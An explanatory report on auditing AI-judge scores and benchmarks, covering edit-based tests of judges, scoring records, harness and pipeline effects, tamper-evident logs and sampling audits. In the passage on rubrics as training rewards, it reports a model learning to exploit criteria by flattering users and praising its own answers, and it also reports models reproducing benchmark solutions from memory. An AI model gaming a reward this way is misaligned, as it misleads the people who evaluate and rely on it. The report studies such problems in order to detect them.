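Suppose citation 3 in Briefing A is one of the ten that pass. It refers to page 14 of a timetable report, which supports the claim. In a copy of the briefing, the tester changes the reference to page 41, which is about staff pensions. The citation should now fail at the second source-support question. The claim is as true as before, so its accuracy verdict should stay the same, as should the other 63 verdicts. The score should fall by exactly 1.5 points, to 65.5.

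| Result on the altered copy | Score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Citation 3 fails and nothing else changes | 65.5 | The verdict depends on the cited page |
| Nothing changes | 67 | The judge didn't check the page, or relied on what it already knew |
| Citation 3, two sound citations and a clarity check fail | 60.5 | One fault has lowered the judge's opinion of the whole briefing |

The tester has to list the expected changes in advance, because some edits should affect several verdicts. For example, correcting the figure in claim 12 from 4.2 million to 2.4 million should change the verdicts on the claim's accuracy and on citation 8, and raise the score from 67 to 69.8.

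The same test can check a stated reason. The judge's reason for failing citation 8 was that the accounts give 2.4 million, not 4.2 million. If the tester supplies a copy of the accounts that gives 4.2 million, the citation should pass. If it fails again, now on the grounds that the page doesn't state the year, the figure can't have been the whole reason for the first failure.

A single edit proves little because some verdicts change by chance. If 2% change when the judge rescores an unaltered briefing, that is one or two of the 65. The tester should measure that rate first, then make several dozen edits across different briefings. If the judge responds correctly to 30 of 40 edits, its true rate of correct responses is probably between 60% and 86%. The tester should also make harmless edits that should not change any verdict, such as replacing "p. 14" with "page 14".

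Both kinds of edit are necessary. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that a judge that always gives the same verdict would pass every test with harmless edits and fail every test with meaningful ones. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit would do the reverse. They tested seven judges on whether a claim goes further than its evidence. Three people decided, without knowing which version was the edited one, whether each edit really made the claim stronger. This avoids using one model's opinion to test another's. The table shows some of the results, with invented examples:

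| Edit | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | "some routes" becomes "most routes" | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | "in dry weather" disappears | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | "faster" becomes "substantially faster" | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | "may cut delays" becomes "cuts delays" | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered (harmless) | "In 2025, costs fell" becomes "Costs fell in 2025" | 8.4% |
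| Format changed (harmless) | A sentence becomes a bullet point | 2.9% |

On average, the seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict most often after meaningful edits (56.1%), and Llama 4 Scout least often (9.3%). Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict after 97.9% of harmless edits, so a team that measured only consistency would have rated it among the best.

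These figures depend partly on where Chen and colleagues set the cut-off on each judge's scale for grading claims. They chose it so that at least 90% of harmless edits left the judge's verdict unchanged. A looser cut-off would have caught more of the meaningful edits but raised more false alarms. The judges were also mostly small, inexpensive models. Still, missing four out of five removed hedges is a serious weakness for a judge of source support, because writers often turn a source's "may" into a plain statement of fact.

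People need to check even edits that are meant to be harmless. Chen and colleagues had to discard two kinds, padding and added detail, because annotators couldn't agree that these edits left the claim unchanged. The study also covered only one criterion, so it doesn't show whether verdicts on others would have stayed the same. An organisation with a rubric of 65 criteria has to test that itself.

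If most meaningful edits change the verdicts they should affect and no others, and harmless edits change none, the organisation has good grounds to say that the judge's verdicts depend on the evidence they cite. This conclusion applies only to the kinds of edit and the version of the judge that the organisation tested. The verdicts may still be incorrect, because the evidence itself may be wrong or incomplete.

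## Recording and publishing what others need to check a score

The change test requires the exact briefing, prompt and judge settings used to produce a score. The organisation has all of these while it is scoring, but an outside reviewer a year later has only what the organisation stored and is willing to share.

### The contents of a scoring record

For Briefing A, a full scoring record would contain these parts:

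| Part | What the organisation stores | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric and aggregation rule | Full text, version number, date and hash | Review the design, and confirm that nobody changed it after scoring |
| Rated item | The exact file of Briefing A | Re-judge any criterion |
| Judge model and settings | Provider, dated model version, temperature, limit on answer length | Re-judge with the same AI judge |
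| Prompts | The full text of every request, with any attached pages | Re-judge under the same conditions, and review the instructions |
| Raw outputs | The judge's complete answers, from every attempt | Recalculate the score from the answers themselves |
| Verdicts | All 65 passes and fails | Recalculate the 67 |
| Evidence items | The passage behind each verdict and its location | Check the evidence |
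| Source copies | The saved documents and their hashes | Check the evidence, including the text around each passage |
| Code | The programs that read the judge's answers and compute the score | Recalculate, and look for errors in the rules |
| Overrides and corrections | Old and new values, with who changed them, when and why | Recalculate the score before and after each change, and re-judge the changed verdicts |

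Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words.

The verdicts and the aggregation rule are enough to recalculate the 67, but checking that the verdicts were recorded correctly also requires the AI judge's raw output. The judge answers in text, and a program has to turn that text into a pass or a fail. If the judge writes "This would pass if the page gave the year", a program that searches for the word "pass" will wrongly record a pass. A reviewer with the raw output can find the mistake, repair the program and recalculate the score without running the judge again.

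The record should include every run of the judge, because otherwise an organisation can run it several times and keep the result it likes. If repeated scores for the same briefing have a standard deviation of 2 points, keeping the highest of three adds about 1.7 points on average.

People will sometimes overrule the judge, often rightly. But if they overwrite its verdicts, a reviewer can't tell whether they corrected every error they found or only the errors that hurt a favoured briefing.

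### How much the conditions can matter

Settings and code look like technical details that a published score could do without. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Berriche, Shalby and colleagues audited eight tests of cybersecurity knowledge and showed how misleading a score can be without them. They ran ten models and varied the steps between question and score. These are some of the largest effects:

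| Model and test | One way of scoring | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, RedSage-Bench | 45.7%, reading the answer from the text it wrote | 86.6%, comparing the probabilities it gave each option |
| Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | 85.9%, reading the answer from its text | 59.2%, comparing probabilities |
| Primus-Merged, RedSage-Bench | 0.3%, requiring an exact match | 80.0%, requiring only the beginning to match |
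| Gemma-4, a CTI-Bench task | 100%, counting only answers the program could read | 0.2%, counting all 1,000 questions |
| GPT-5.4, SecEval | 0.3%, with a limit of 5 tokens | 81.4%, with a limit of 16 tokens |

Tokens are the words and parts of words that models write in. GPT-5.4's hosting platform rejected any output limit below 16 tokens, so every request with a limit of 5 failed. The 0.3% score came from error messages containing letters that happened to match the right answers. That is a bug, and so is a score of 100% based on two readable answers out of 1,000.

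The first two rows are harder to resolve. Gemma-4 scores 40 points below Qwen3.6 under one method and 27 points above it under the other, and Berriche and colleagues don't consider either method better in general. A reader who sees only "Gemma-4: 86.6%" can't tell that the other method would reverse the ranking.

Most models were less sensitive. The median change was 2.8 points among the eight models affected by the choice between text and probabilities. But a reader who sees only a score can't tell whether it came from one of the more sensitive models.

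The record needs to include the program that ran, because a written description of the conditions may not be enough. The paper behind another of the tests, CyberMetric, specified a temperature of 1.0, but the released program in effect always chose the most likely word. For Primus-Merged, a model specialised in cybersecurity, this difference changed whether the answer was right on 274 of 500 questions and moved the score by 40 points. Across the eight tests, the documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of 72 settings.

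The *harness*, the software that sends a model its tasks and controls what it can carry from one step to the next, can matter as much as the scoring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model on a test built from unfamiliar games. With the Standard harness, which lets the model choose which notes to carry forward, Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000. With the Provider Adapter harness, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

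According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect in an earlier model.

Both of Astra's scores are genuine. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapter score is closer to what a customer using OpenAI's own tools would get. Either score can mislead when it is reported without its harness. Many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The like-for-like figure was 62.7%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now explains both harnesses next to the results.

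ARC Prize describes the reasoning that the adapter preserves as opaque, so even a reviewer with the complete log probably could not read part of what the model relied on.

### A shared format for results

If every organisation uses its own record format, reviewers have to spend time converting files. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for AI model test results and a public collection of results in that format. Each run gets one file with four blocks: who reported the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores. An optional second file holds the individual questions, answers and scores. The main file can include the second file's checksum, which works like a hash. If an AI judge gave the scores, the format has fields for the judge model and its prompt.

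The format also records what a metric means. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, is calculated from the model's total error divided by the length of the text. For Llama-2-7B, the same total error gives 5.47 if length is counted in tokens and 8.79 if it is counted in words, and papers report both as perplexity.

Nobody can edit a record once the collection has accepted it. Contributors fix mistakes by adding a correction or retraction. The collection also keeps conflicting results, such as the two published scores for the model LLaMA 65B on a knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8, which came from different evaluation harnesses.

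The same rule would suit the briefings. If the city corrects its accounts to show that the bus programme did cost 4.2 million, claim 12 and citation 8 would both pass, and Briefing A's score would rise from 67 to 69.8. The organisation should publish the 69.8 as a correction and keep the original 67 published too, because someone may already have acted on the 67.

A format can't supply information that nobody recorded, and in about 98% of the collection's results, the name of the service that ran the model is missing or marked unknown. Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because strict requirements would have excluded most existing results.

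### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) describes a website that combines this collection's results with descriptions of the tests and basic facts about the models. The website places every score on a path with up to five levels: a family of related tests, a composite of several tests, a single test, a part of that test, and the metric.

One example starts from a single record for GPT-4o on HELM Capabilities, a composite benchmark from Stanford University. The software splits the record's six numbers into separate results. Five are scores on individual tests (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, WildBench and Omni-MATH), and readers can compare each with other organisations' results on the same test. GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro, for instance, is 0.713. The sixth number is the mean of the five, 0.634. The software marks it as a summary and leaves it out of averages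 across the collection, which would otherwise count the same results twice.

The briefings need that label too. A reader who averaged all five numbers published for Briefing A (the four dimension scores and the 67) would get 73.4, which reflects neither the stated weights nor equal weights for the four dimensions.

Splitting the record makes recalculation possible, but not a rerun. In the GPT-4o example, the version of the testing software and the service that ran the model are both "unknown". The site draws attention to such gaps with four signals:

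- *Reproducibility* flags a result if basic settings are missing. For most tests these are only the temperature and the limit on answer length.
- *Completeness* is the average share of 28 fields that someone has filled in for a test.
- *Provenance* shows whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and lists risks linked to the test.
- *Comparability* flags scores for the same model and metric that differ by more than 5% of the scale.

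Of about 50,000 combinations of model, test and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. For 180 pairs of model and test that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' reports contained none of these settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average. Independent confirmation was rare, since 98.2% of all pairs had been reported by only one party. The site could compare scores published by several organisations in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale.

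Some of those disagreements may come from matching errors. The software has to identify "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as the same model. A manual check found that it matched 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of tests. The site also lists two MMLU-Pro scores for "Llama 3.2", 20.9% from one organisation and 61.8% from another. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so these scores could well belong to different models.

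A poor test can still have good signals. A result can avoid the reproducibility flag even if nobody recorded the hardware, and completeness measures only how much has been documented. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of quality, which is partly why they give no grades.

### What a rerun can establish

A reviewer with a good record of how a score was produced may want to rerun the judge, and can hope for one of three results, depending on the judge.

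*Exact repetition* means getting the same answers word for word. It usually requires a model the reviewer can download and run with the same software, settings and often hardware. Small rounding differences between machines can change one word, which can then change the words after it. With a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, the reviewer controls few of these things and can't count on identical answers even at a temperature of zero.

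*Statistical repetition* tests whether the new results differ from the old ones by more than chance would explain. If 2% of the 65 verdicts normally change on rescoring, and the changes are independent, five or more will change in only about 1% of rescorings. A reviewer who sees five changes should therefore suspect that the model, prompt or settings are different.

Once a provider withdraws the model, reviewers are limited to *inspection of stored outputs*. They can still recalculate the score, check the evidence and have people or another judge answer the criteria again, but nobody can check whether the named model gave the recorded answers. For hosted models, Berriche and colleagues recommend recording the exact model identifier and the time of the run. With that record, a reviewer at least knows which model the organisation claims to have used.

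A failed rerun needs investigation before anyone draws conclusions from it. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM and compared the answers one by one with the official ones, which revealed details that the averages alone would not have shown. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, and random variation could explain the rest. On a reasoning test, the official answers from one model, Pythia, were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced text and scored slightly higher. On a third test, the two runs followed the same recipe but shared no questions, because a change in the data software had reordered the rows.

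A successful rerun shows only that the judge is consistent, not that its verdicts are right.

### Doing Business and altered inputs

The World Bank's *Doing Business* index ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The bank published each country's scores for separate topics, such as starting a business and paying taxes, so readers could see which topics raised or lowered its rank.

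In June 2020, staff reported irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions of the World Bank's *Doing Business* index, and management paused the next edition, according to the Bank's archive. The Bank's directors later released an outside investigation (*Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business*, 2021), and the Bank ended the index the same day (World Bank, 2021).

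WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated, found irregularities affecting China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, according to NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report*. According to Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021), insiders under pressure from national governments pushed the researchers to change their findings, and the researchers did. The Bank's earlier review had concluded that China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition instead of 78th.

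The published topic scores offered little protection, because a change to the underlying data alters the topic score and the total together. A reader who redid the sums would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, every sum in Briefing A's published table would still be correct if a manager quietly changed three failed claims to passes. Accuracy would rise from 60% to 70%, the briefing would meet the accuracy floor, and the overall score would become 71.

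An evidence check can catch the change only if the reviewer happens to pick one of the three claims and the manager hasn't replaced the evidence as well. The organisation can make such changes much easier to find by keeping a record that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

### Hashes, logs and cryptographic proofs

Hashes can protect the rubric as well as the saved sources. If the organisation publishes the rubric's hash before scoring, it can't later swap in a rubric that favours Briefing B and claim to have used it all along.

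A hash alone does not hide a very short secret. If a file contains only "pass" or "fail", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches the published hash. The organisation can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, then revealing the string when it releases the verdict.

An *append-only log* applies the same idea to a series of events. Each new entry, such as a verdict or an override, includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Correcting entry 41 changes its hash too, so it no longer matches the one stored in entry 42. An organisation that controls the log could still rebuild it from entry 40 onwards, so it needs to send the latest hash regularly to a body it doesn't control, such as a public archive. A rebuilt log would then not match the hashes already sent.

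A related arrangement, called a Merkle tree, hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash is left, which the organisation publishes. The organisation can later show a writer the verdict on claim 12 and prove that this verdict was among the original 65 by revealing at most seven other hashes, without disclosing any other verdict.

Such a log would show the manager's three changes. But it can't show that an entry was true when someone added it. If a researcher is pressured into altering a figure before the first entry, the log will contain only the altered figure. It also can't reveal runs that nobody entered, so an organisation could still score a briefing ten times and log only the best attempt. Announcing the number of runs in advance makes that harder to hide, and a provider's own usage records could confirm the number.

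*Cryptographic proofs of evaluation* let others check whether the named model really produced the outputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) describes one approach. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It then runs the model and produces a short mathematical proof that those exact weights gave the stated results on the stated inputs. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the weights. This would help most when the judge is a hosted or withdrawn model, but producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, so the method is hard to use with the largest models.

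The guarantee covers only the calculation. A proof could show that a particular judge read the city's accounts and failed claim 12, even if the accounts were wrong or the criterion was badly worded. The proof also doesn't show that a developer offers its customers the same model it tested, unless the developer proves that this model produced the answers they receive.

### The costs of openness

The simplest way to make a score auditable is to publish the whole record, but writers and model developers will read it too.

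Publishing a rubric shows writers what to aim for, which is often good. Writers who know that raters will compare every figure with its source have a reason to get the figures right, because there is no easier way to pass. Other criteria are easier to satisfy without improving the work. For example, Briefing B covers only five of the ten required topics. If covering a topic means only mentioning it, five added sentences would raise B's score from 67 to 77, and the reader would learn almost nothing. Requiring a specific fact about each topic would prevent this better than keeping the topics secret, which would be unfair to writers who would gladly have covered them.

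The pressure is much greater when a rubric becomes a training reward. Chen and colleagues describe how rubrics have moved from scoring finished answers to training the models that write them. During training, a model produces many answers, and training reinforces whatever earns a high score, including tricks that no human writer would think of. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang and colleagues reported that their model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria in early training runs. In answers with suspiciously high rewards, they found recurring patterns, such as flattering the user and praising the answer's own quality. They wrote a separate rubric to penalise these patterns.

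Repairing a rubric in this way helps only with tricks already found. Roy and colleagues' deliberate attacks often succeeded even after repairs, though they don't show how often ordinary training would find the same loopholes. A score on a rubric that the developer used in training is still weak evidence of quality. An organisation that publishes its rubric should ask developers whether they used it in training, and should keep some criteria for testing only.

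Publishing test questions raises a similar problem. Once the questions and answers are public, they can end up in models' training data, and a high score may then reflect memorisation. Sources can also be confidential. If the evidence for claim 12 were the contract with the bus company instead of the public accounts, the organisation might have no right to publish it.

### Held-back items, delayed release and restricted access

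There are three common ways to limit these costs, and each gives up a different part of the audit:

| Approach | What the public can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back some items | Everything about the published items, and only totals for the rest | The hidden items can still leak during testing |
| Release everything later | Only hashes at first, then the whole record | People have already acted on the score |
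| Give access to reviewers only | What the reviewers report | Everyone else has to trust the reviewers |

Holding back some test questions can reveal gaming. Suppose the organisation divides 400 questions at random into two equal halves and publishes one. If a model then gets 90% of the public questions right and 75% of the hidden ones, the gap is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 7. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, so the model has probably been exposed to the public questions or close copies of them. Testing a hosted model means sending the hidden questions to its provider, so they don't stay secret and the organisation has to replace them from time to time.

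Delayed release suits questions that the organisation intends to retire anyway. The organisation should publish the record's hash with the score, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it changed the record during the delay. A record released a year later is little help to a buyer who has to choose a briefing this week, but others can use it to check whether the organisation's past scores deserve trust.

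Restricted access is the only one of the three that works for sources that must stay private permanently. Its value depends on how much the reviewers can see and report. A reviewer who gets a hand-picked sample, or who needs the organisation's permission to publish, can't offer readers much assurance.

Evaluators can also release only part of their records. Berriche and colleagues publish their total scores and settings in the shared format but withhold the individual questions for ethical reasons. Others can see how they obtained each score but can't use those records to re-judge the answers.

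The briefings need little of this secrecy because they and most of their sources are public. The organisation can publish the rubric in advance and nearly the whole record with each score. If a briefing contains too many claims to check them all, the organisation can draw 30 at random after the writer submits the briefing. The writer then knows how the raters will check claims but not which ones they will choose, so the safest response is to get all of them right.

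## How an outside reviewer audits a score

A complete record lets a reviewer check any verdict, but there are usually too many to check them all. Suppose the organisation has now scored 500 briefings on the same 65 criteria, which makes 32,500 verdicts. At ten minutes each, one person would need about three years to recheck them. The reviewer therefore has to work from a sample, and the result depends on how they choose it and how often their own judgements are right.

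### Fix the claim, then redo the sums

The reviewer and the organisation should first agree on a claim that the audit could clearly contradict, such as "In the 500 briefings scored this year, at most 5% of the points rest on wrong verdicts." The claim "our scores are reliable" is too vague to test. The two parties also agree on the version of the rubric, what counts as a wrong verdict, and how many verdicts the reviewer will check. The organisation then gives the reviewer a hash of the whole record, so that it can't correct a verdict unnoticed after learning that the verdict is in the sample.

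Next, the reviewer recalculates the scores, because a program can recompute all 500 totals from the judge's raw answers in minutes. If some totals don't match, the reviewer should find out why before going on. A program that misreads one form of answer may have recorded hundreds of verdicts wrongly, and checking by hand would find them only one at a time.

### Drawing verdicts in proportion to their points

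A wrong verdict on clarity moves a score by 2 points, while a wrong verdict on a factual claim moves it by only 1.33. The reviewer can allow for this by making each verdict's chance of selection proportional to its points, instead of using a simple random sample, which gives every verdict the same chance. Financial auditors do something similar when they sample invoices by value.

Every briefing has 100 points to award, so the procedure is simple:

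1. Pick one of the 500 briefings at random.
2. Pick a dimension, with chances equal to the weights: 40% for accuracy, 30% for source support, 20% for coverage and 10% for clarity.
3. Pick one of that dimension's criteria at random.
4. Repeat until the sample is complete. If the same verdict comes up twice, count it twice.

The sample should include failed criteria as well as passed ones, because a wrong fail lowers a briefing's score by as much as a wrong pass raises it. The random numbers should come from a public source, such as a lottery draw held after the organisation has handed over the hash, so that neither side can steer the selection.

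If a share *p* of all points rests on wrong verdicts, the reviewer finds an error on each draw with probability *p*, and finds none in *n* draws with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 5% and *n* = 59, this is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. A reviewer who finds no error in 59 draws can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the points rest on wrong verdicts.

The 500 briefings have 50,000 points between them, and 5% of that is 2,500, or 5 points per briefing. A wrong verdict moves a score by exactly the points it carries, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The average error in a briefing's score is therefore at most about 5 points. (This step relies on the weighted arithmetic mean. Under a geometric mean, a wrong verdict can move the total by more than its nominal points.)

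When the sample does contain errors, the bound is the value of *p* at which a sample would have that many errors or fewer only 5% of the time. For three errors in 100 draws, the best estimate is 3% and the bound is about 7.6%, or 7.6 points per briefing.

The number of draws needed hardly depends on the number of briefings, so 59 would also be enough for 5,000 briefings. The reviewer needs 149 draws without an error for a tighter bound of 2%, and 299 for 1%.

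Today's AI judges would rarely produce a clean sample. If 10% of the points rested on wrong verdicts, as in the earlier example of a judge's error rates, all 59 draws would be clean in about one audit in 500. An organisation with only 1% of its points wrong would still fail to get a clean sample 45% of the time. A plan that tolerates a few errors is fairer. The reviewer can keep the 5% bound by allowing at most one error in 93 draws or three in 153.

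The reviewer has to choose one of these plans in advance. Suppose the reviewer starts with 59 draws and extends the sample to 93 if one of them is an error. If 5% of the points are really wrong, the chance of passing the audit by luck rises from 4.8% to about 7.5%, and further extensions would raise it more.

### Why a clean sample doesn't clear a single briefing

The 59 draws fall on about 56 different briefings, so the reviewer hasn't checked any verdicts in the other 444. The bound limits the total number of wrong points but not how they are spread across briefings. All 500 scores could be off by 5 points, or 25 briefings could have every verdict wrong while the other 475 have none wrong. Either case would produce a sample with no errors about one time in 20.

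Small, deliberate changes are even harder to find this way. If a manager changed three of Briefing A's failed claims to passes, that would affect 4 of the 50,000 points. The 59 draws would have about a 0.5% chance of including any of those claims.

Sampling within one briefing saves little work. To be 95% confident that no more than three of Briefing A's 65 verdicts are wrong, the reviewer would have to check 34 chosen at random and find no errors. If a decision depends on one briefing, the reviewer might as well check all 65.

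The overall bound doesn't apply to each dimension either. Only about 18 of the 59 draws concern source support. If all 18 are correct, the bound for that dimension is about 15%, which may be too loose for an official who wants to quote the citations.

The reviewer should therefore add targeted checks where a few errors would matter a lot or are more likely than elsewhere:

- briefings close to a threshold, such as those with exactly 21 correct claims out of 30, where one wrong pass decides whether the briefing meets the accuracy floor
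- verdicts that a person at the organisation changed after the AI judge had given them
- kinds of verdict that the judge often got wrong on the anchor set
- briefings whose writers or subjects have ties to the organisation

The calculation of the bound should exclude the results of these checks. The reviewer picked those verdicts because they looked risky, so their error rate is probably higher than that of the whole set.

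### Check the evidence and judge again

Two people should check each verdict in the sample. The first opens the scoring record, finds the quoted passage in the saved source, reads the text around it, and decides whether it supports the verdict. The second gets only the briefing, the criterion and the saved sources, and reaches their own verdict on the criterion. They shouldn't see the quotation, because a highlighted line about the bus programme's cost would draw their attention away from a footnote about fuel.

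The two checks can disagree. The original judge may have correctly passed a citation but quoted the wrong line. That doesn't change the score, so it doesn't count as an error in the bound, but a reader couldn't have confirmed the verdict from the quoted line. The reviewer should count such cases separately.

If the organisation can't produce the record for a verdict in the sample, the reviewer should count the verdict as wrong. Otherwise, the organisation could improve its result by losing awkward records. Two missing records among 59 draws, with no other problem, raise the upper bound on the error rate from 5% to about 10%.

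### How often the reviewer is wrong

The bound holds only if the reviewer catches every wrong verdict. If the reviewer catches only a share *c* of them, the true bound is the calculated one divided by *c*. For a reviewer who catches 80%, a clean sample of 59 supports a bound of about 6.2% instead of 5%.

Even trained coders disagree on some scores. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), two trained coders scored what 11 AI benchmarks measure, using eight dimensions with three levels each. They agreed on 81 of 88 scores (kappa 0.85). On the dimension for whether a benchmark tests how a model handles unclear requests, they agreed on only 8 of 11 (kappa 0.58).

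Agreement is lower still for judgements about quality. In six sets of human-rated texts that Rao and Callison-Burch used to test AI judges, a single rater gave the same level as the rounded average of the other raters only 51% to 73% of the time. Those raters mostly chose between several levels, so pass-or-fail criteria should produce more agreement. But a reviewer's answer is another opinion, so one reviewer's disagreement shouldn't be enough to overturn a verdict.

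Having a second AI model do the re-judging saves money, but language models nearly always repeated the most confident errors of the classifier Jev. Rao and Callison-Burch found nearly as strong a pattern with Decider, a classifier from a different company, Perplexity. The language models repeated Decider's answer in 86.5% of their verdicts on its most confident errors, compared with the 47.9% expected if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same vendors still repeated it 79.8% of the time. Combining the verdicts of several judges didn't clearly beat the best single judge.

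Some of these errors may be defensible, since 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors on texts with several human raters were on questions the raters themselves disagreed on. Even so, if a second judge disagreed with only 13.5% of wrong verdicts, up to 37% of the points could still be wrong after 59 draws without a disagreement. The second judge is more useful for choosing which points to check, because a disagreement between two models gives a person a reason to look.

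A reviewer who sees the original verdict may also be inclined to accept it, particularly when it comes with a fluent explanation. Psychologists call this anchoring. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a programming test, the engineers had to judge each task themselves before they read an automated review's analysis. This is a sensible precaution, but OpenAI doesn't compare them with engineers who read the analysis first, so the audit doesn't show how large the effect would have been.

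The reviewer can measure the effect on the actual rubric by planting errors. Suppose the reviewer takes 40 verdicts whose right answers are known, reverses them, and mixes them with sound ones. People who judge without seeing the verdicts contradict 34 of the 40 (85%), while people who see each verdict and its explanation contradict 24 (60%). If a sample of 59 verdicts then turned up no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 5.8% for the first group and 8.3% for the second. The same test shows how often reviewers reject sound verdicts. If they reject 3%, a sample of 100 sound verdicts will appear to contain about three errors.

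### Settle disagreements and keep the log

For each verdict that someone disputes, a third person compares the arguments with the wording of the rubric and decides. It helps if this person doesn't know which answer came from the organisation. The reviewer then writes down every disputed case, including those in which the original verdict survived. In an audit of 100 draws, the log might look like this:

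| Verdict | Original | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Final | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing 31, citation 5 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | The source gives a monthly cost, and the rubric allows multiplying by twelve |
| Briefing 112, citation 9 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | The source says the scheme "may" cut delays, while the briefing says it does |
| Briefing 208, topic "fares" | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | A footnote on page 14 gives the ticket price |
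| Briefing 340, clarity check 2 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Unsettled | The rubric doesn't define "technical term" |

The bound is 7.6% if the unsettled case counts as an error (three errors in 100) and 6.2% if it counts as correct (two errors in 100). With the log, readers who disagree about that case can choose the figure that fits their view.

Vishwarupe and colleagues published a log of this kind for their main audit, with both coders' scores, the final score and the basis for each of the seven disagreements. The coders discussed each case against the written definitions and chose the lower score when in doubt. Two cases went to a senior adjudicator, and six of the seven ended with the lower score. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the rule of choosing the lower score as conservative, but lower scores favour their argument that benchmarks measure too little of how AI systems support their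 users.

A later disagreement concerned the paper's main finding, that none of the benchmarks examined measures whether a model helps users check its output. When the coders scored five more benchmarks, one coder gave HELM partial credit for this and the other gave none. The final score was zero, which may well be right, because HELM's explanation measures seem to be meant for researchers. But because the paper reports the disagreement, a reader can instead describe the result as "none of 16, with one disputed".

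### Review the design and report

By this stage the reviewer has read dozens of verdicts closely and knows where the rubric causes trouble. If most of the unsettled cases concern the same clarity check, the fault is probably in the check's wording rather than in the people who applied it. Last, the reviewer asks whether the criteria and weights fit the score's name and purpose. A serious design fault found this late would mean the sampling was pointless, but a quick look at the rubric before the audit starts can catch the worst cases.

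The audit report should contain enough for someone else to audit the audit:

- the claim, and whether the results support it
- how the reviewer drew the sample, including the public random numbers
- the errors found in each direction, the bound, and the reviewer's estimated catch rate
- the results of the targeted checks, separately
- the log of disagreements
- anything the reviewer asked for and didn't get
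- who paid for the audit, and any other ties between the reviewer and the organisation

### Item-level audits of three AI benchmarks

Audits of the test questions in several widely used AI benchmarks suggest that expert-made criteria can contain far more errors than their users assume.

| Benchmark | Made by | Audited by | What the audit covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, from an older benchmark | OpenAI | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because a model often failed them | At least 59.4% of the 138 flawed |
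| SWE-Bench Pro | Scale AI | OpenAI | The 731 public tasks, with close review of 286 that a filter had flagged | About 30% of the 731 broken |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | Epoch AI | The full set of mathematics problems | Errors in 42% |

In the two programming benchmarks, a model gets a description of a problem in a real software project and has to change the code. Hidden tests decide whether the change passes. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three experts reviewed each problem when the company put the set together in 2024. For the new audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team confirmed every fault they reported.

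In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests, for example, checked for a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem's description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. Another 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and a broken test is one reason for such failures, so the 59.4% (82 problems) isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. If the 362 problems it didn't pick were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

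A reviewer who checks only failures will miss undeserved passes. OpenAI found some by other means. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. For one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail recalled from the project's later release notes. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory.

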